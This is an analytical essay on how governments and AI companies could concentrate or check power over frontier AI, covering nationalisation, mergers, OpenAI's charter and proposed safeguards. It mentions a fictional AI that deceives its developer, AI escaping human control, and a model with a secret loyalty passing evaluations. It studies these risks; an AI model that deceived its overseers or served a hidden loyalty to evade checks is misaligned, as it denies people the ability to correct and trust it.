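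Export controls can work within days, as they did when the government restricted Claude Fable 5. But they limit whom a company may sell to, not what it does with the model itself. A leader that couldn't sell its best model abroad would have more chips free for research. Controls on chips also protect an American leader by holding back foreign competitors.

Nationalisation would go much further. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so. In a three-month takeoff, a seizure might achieve its purpose before a court could reverse it, whether the president wanted to protect the public or to gain personal control of a superintelligence.

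The American constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would cost about a fifth of a year's federal spending, but courts can settle the amount later, so the price needn't delay a seizure. Using the company after seizing it could be harder. Soldiers can cut the power to a data centre, but they can't make the AI work for the government if it obeys only the company's executives.

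A break-up would normally take too long. The Justice Department sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company split up in 1984. An AI developer would be easier to divide than a telephone network, because every successor could have a complete copy of the best model. If a government split the leader into four companies, each with a quarter of the chips, there would be no lag between them. Each would do research at 44 per cent of the old company's speed, using the illustrative value of 0.6 for λ, which measures how well researchers work in parallel. The government would need a new law unless the leader had broken an existing one, and it would have to act while it could still enforce the decision.

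### How a government could create the single developer

A government could use the same powers to give one company a monopoly. This happens in "slowdown", one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In that ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain discovers that its most advanced AI has been deceiving it, shuts that AI down, and returns to an older model that its staff can understand better.

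This takes time, and a Chinese developer is close behind. To protect the American lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to stop the trailing American companies' most advanced AI projects and transfer most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

If a government raised OpenBrain's share of chips from a fifth to half, OpenBrain would no longer need a fourfold advantage in software to do more work than all its rivals combined. OpenBrain would need about six months to reach that share by buying every newly made chip, while a government might get it there in weeks.

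There is a serious argument for doing this. With 2.5 times as many chips, OpenBrain could continue its research at the old speed on 40 per cent of them and use the rest to check whether its AI was safe. No rival at home could overtake it in the meantime. But a small group of officials and executives would control the only frontier AI in the country. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they don't endorse many of the choices in this ending.

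*AI 2027* is fiction, so it shows only how such a decision might come about. But the American government has helped to create a dominant technology company before. In 1919 the US Navy didn't want a British-owned company to control radio, so it encouraged General Electric to buy that company's American business. The result was the Radio Corporation of America, which soon held the patents of most of its potential rivals. The government had more than a decade to reconsider before the Justice Department sued in 1930 to undo the arrangement. Two years later, General Electric had to give up its stake.

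### When the government is the company's partner

These powers are useful only if officials want to use them against the leader. A government that relied on the leader's AI for its own defence would hesitate to restrict it. Officials might also support the company to stay ahead of China, raise tax revenue or protect an investment. In 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. If it owned a similar share of the leading AI developer, it would profit from that company's monopoly.

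The alliance could help either partner dominate the other. The company could use the government to remove its competitors, as OpenBrain does. A president could use the company's AI to replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order. An outsider might not be able to tell which partner was in charge.

A federal country has some protection against this because its authorities don't all answer to the same person. In November 2026, while the federal government still relied on voluntary promises, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Foreign governments that host the company's data centres or suppliers also have influence. But lawsuits usually take years, and a president can pressure allies.

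### One developer or several?

A government that can set the number of frontier developers needs to know how many it wants. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several.

The main argument for a single project is that it would have more time. When several developers are a few weeks apart, none of them can stop for a month to test a worrying model without falling behind. A single project would have no domestic rival to overtake it during a pause. Each extra developer also adds another chance of disaster. If each of four developers had a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 19 per cent. The chances aren't actually independent, because the developers use similar methods, but one reckless company could still cause a disaster.

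Competition also encourages some safety work. Developers have reasons to expose flaws in each other's models and to publish research that makes them look responsible. Customers may also prefer a safer product if they can recognise one. Forethought adds that regulation could slow a domestic race without merging the companies, and that teams inside a single project might race each other.

Merging the American developers could ease a race with China or make it worse. Pooling their chips would speed up research. If λ is 0.6, having 2.5 times as many chips would cut six months of work to about three and a half. The United States could use the time saved for safety work and still be first. But China might respond by merging its own developers, which would erase much of the time saved. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and politicians who had created it to beat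 China would find it hard to order a pause.

Merging the developers into one project would also affect the risk of model theft. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and would probably get more help from the government, but foreign spies would try harder to break in. Forethought doubts that a merger would make theft by China less likely. A merger would do more to protect the model from weaker attackers.

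The main argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no competitor able to recognise a hidden loyalty in its AI, and no commercial need to sell its best model, so everyone else would have worse AI. It would also be closer to the government than several companies could be, because a president has limited time for each. Its designers could limit its power, for instance by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But the project would follow such rules only while they remained in force, whereas companies facing competition have to sell their best products to survive. Forethought asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

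It tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, though it describes the question as very uncertain. That seems right if the danger is that one company comes to dominate, because merging the developers would already complete the hardest steps of a takeover. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to escape human control than to serve a dictator could reasonably prefer a single project.

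Having several developers doesn't guarantee much safety. Three companies that are a few weeks apart at the normal pace of progress can restrain each other, but not if the leader's software becomes 8 times, or thousands of times, as efficient as the others'. Cotra notes on Planned Obsolescence that deliberately keeping several companies at the same level would be difficult, and that a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe.

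A third arrangement is a single project that belongs to several countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* proposes that a coalition of democracies lead it, with fixed voting shares and a time limit. Countries outside the coalition would receive benefits and guarantees of sovereignty. No single president or chief executive could easily take over the project. But the members would have to agree on these terms before the intelligence explosion, and a temporary government with the world's only superintelligence might stay in power past its time limit.

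### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Developers could also reduce their number voluntarily. In its charter, OpenAI promises to assist a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise is meant to prevent a race in the last stage of development, when haste would be most dangerous.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a like-minded rival and assist it if the rival comes close to building AGI first. That may happen soon if Jack Clark is right that AI able to build its own successor will probably exist by the end of 2028, though such an AI might not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. The charter leaves the details to later agreements and lets OpenAI judge whether the condition is met and whether the rival shares its values. When Anthropic overtook it in revenue, OpenAI responded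 by cutting prices.

If several developers were only weeks apart, each could claim to be the one that deserved help. Keeping the promise would also create the concentration of power that OpenAI's founders had wanted to prevent, because OpenAI's chips and staff would put the leader further ahead of everyone else. OpenAI would be in a better position if it asked for something in return, such as seats on the leader's board and continued access to its models, while it still had chips to offer.

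### Proposed safeguards

Cotra proposes that any model a company uses internally should also be for sale. The leading company would no longer be able to keep its best automated researchers to itself for months, and its rivals could use them to catch up. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to sell the unreleased models that METR examined.

A company could avoid such a rule by setting a price nobody would pay, limiting each customer's use, or running unfinished versions of a model that it didn't count as a product. Even customers with the same model would have far less computing power to run it than the developer. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, guessed that developers use about 10,000 times as much compute for their own AI work as ordinary users can. The rule could also endanger the public if the model is good at hacking or designing pathogens. Selling only to approved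 developers and public agencies would reduce that danger and still keep the leader from having the model to itself, but somebody would have to decide whom to approve.

Her other proposal is to train AI to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training it differently. The AIs would then refuse to help an executive sabotage a competitor or seize a government building. Today such a plan needs many people, any of whom might object. AI that obeyed orders without question would remove that protection.

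However, much of what could make a company dominant is legal, such as outbidding everyone for chips or keeping its discoveries secret. If the company or its allies gained control of the legislature, they could change the laws that the AI obeyed. The AI would also have to decide quickly which of two conflicting orders was lawful, and judges often disagree on such questions.

Both proposals need an outsider to check that the company complies, and current evaluations don't do this. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developer. A model with a secret loyalty to the chief executive would be doing what its developer wanted, so it could pass.

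MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and access to advanced AI across several democracies. Any host country could then cut off power to the data centres on its territory, and no single government could seize them all. But if each country had an equal share, one acting alone would have little influence. If a company's chips were spread over five countries and one withdrew, the company's research would slow by about 13 per cent, using the same λ of 0.6. If three withdrew, it would slow by 42 per cent. The hosts would therefore need to agree on when to act together. More locations would also give thieves more places to steal the model's weights, and a host could take the chips for itself.

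Forethought has also proposed an international convention that would take effect once AI reached defined levels of ability. The United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on how to handle the explosion. A month is very little time to write a treaty, so governments would need drafts ready beforehand. If the closest foreign developer were three months behind and didn't pause, the American lead would shrink to two months, which at one doubling a month would cut it from a factor of 8 to a factor of 4. Somebody would also have to notice that AI had reached the agreed level. Anthropic may have passed its own threshold months before METR's findings came out, even though it had invited METR to look.
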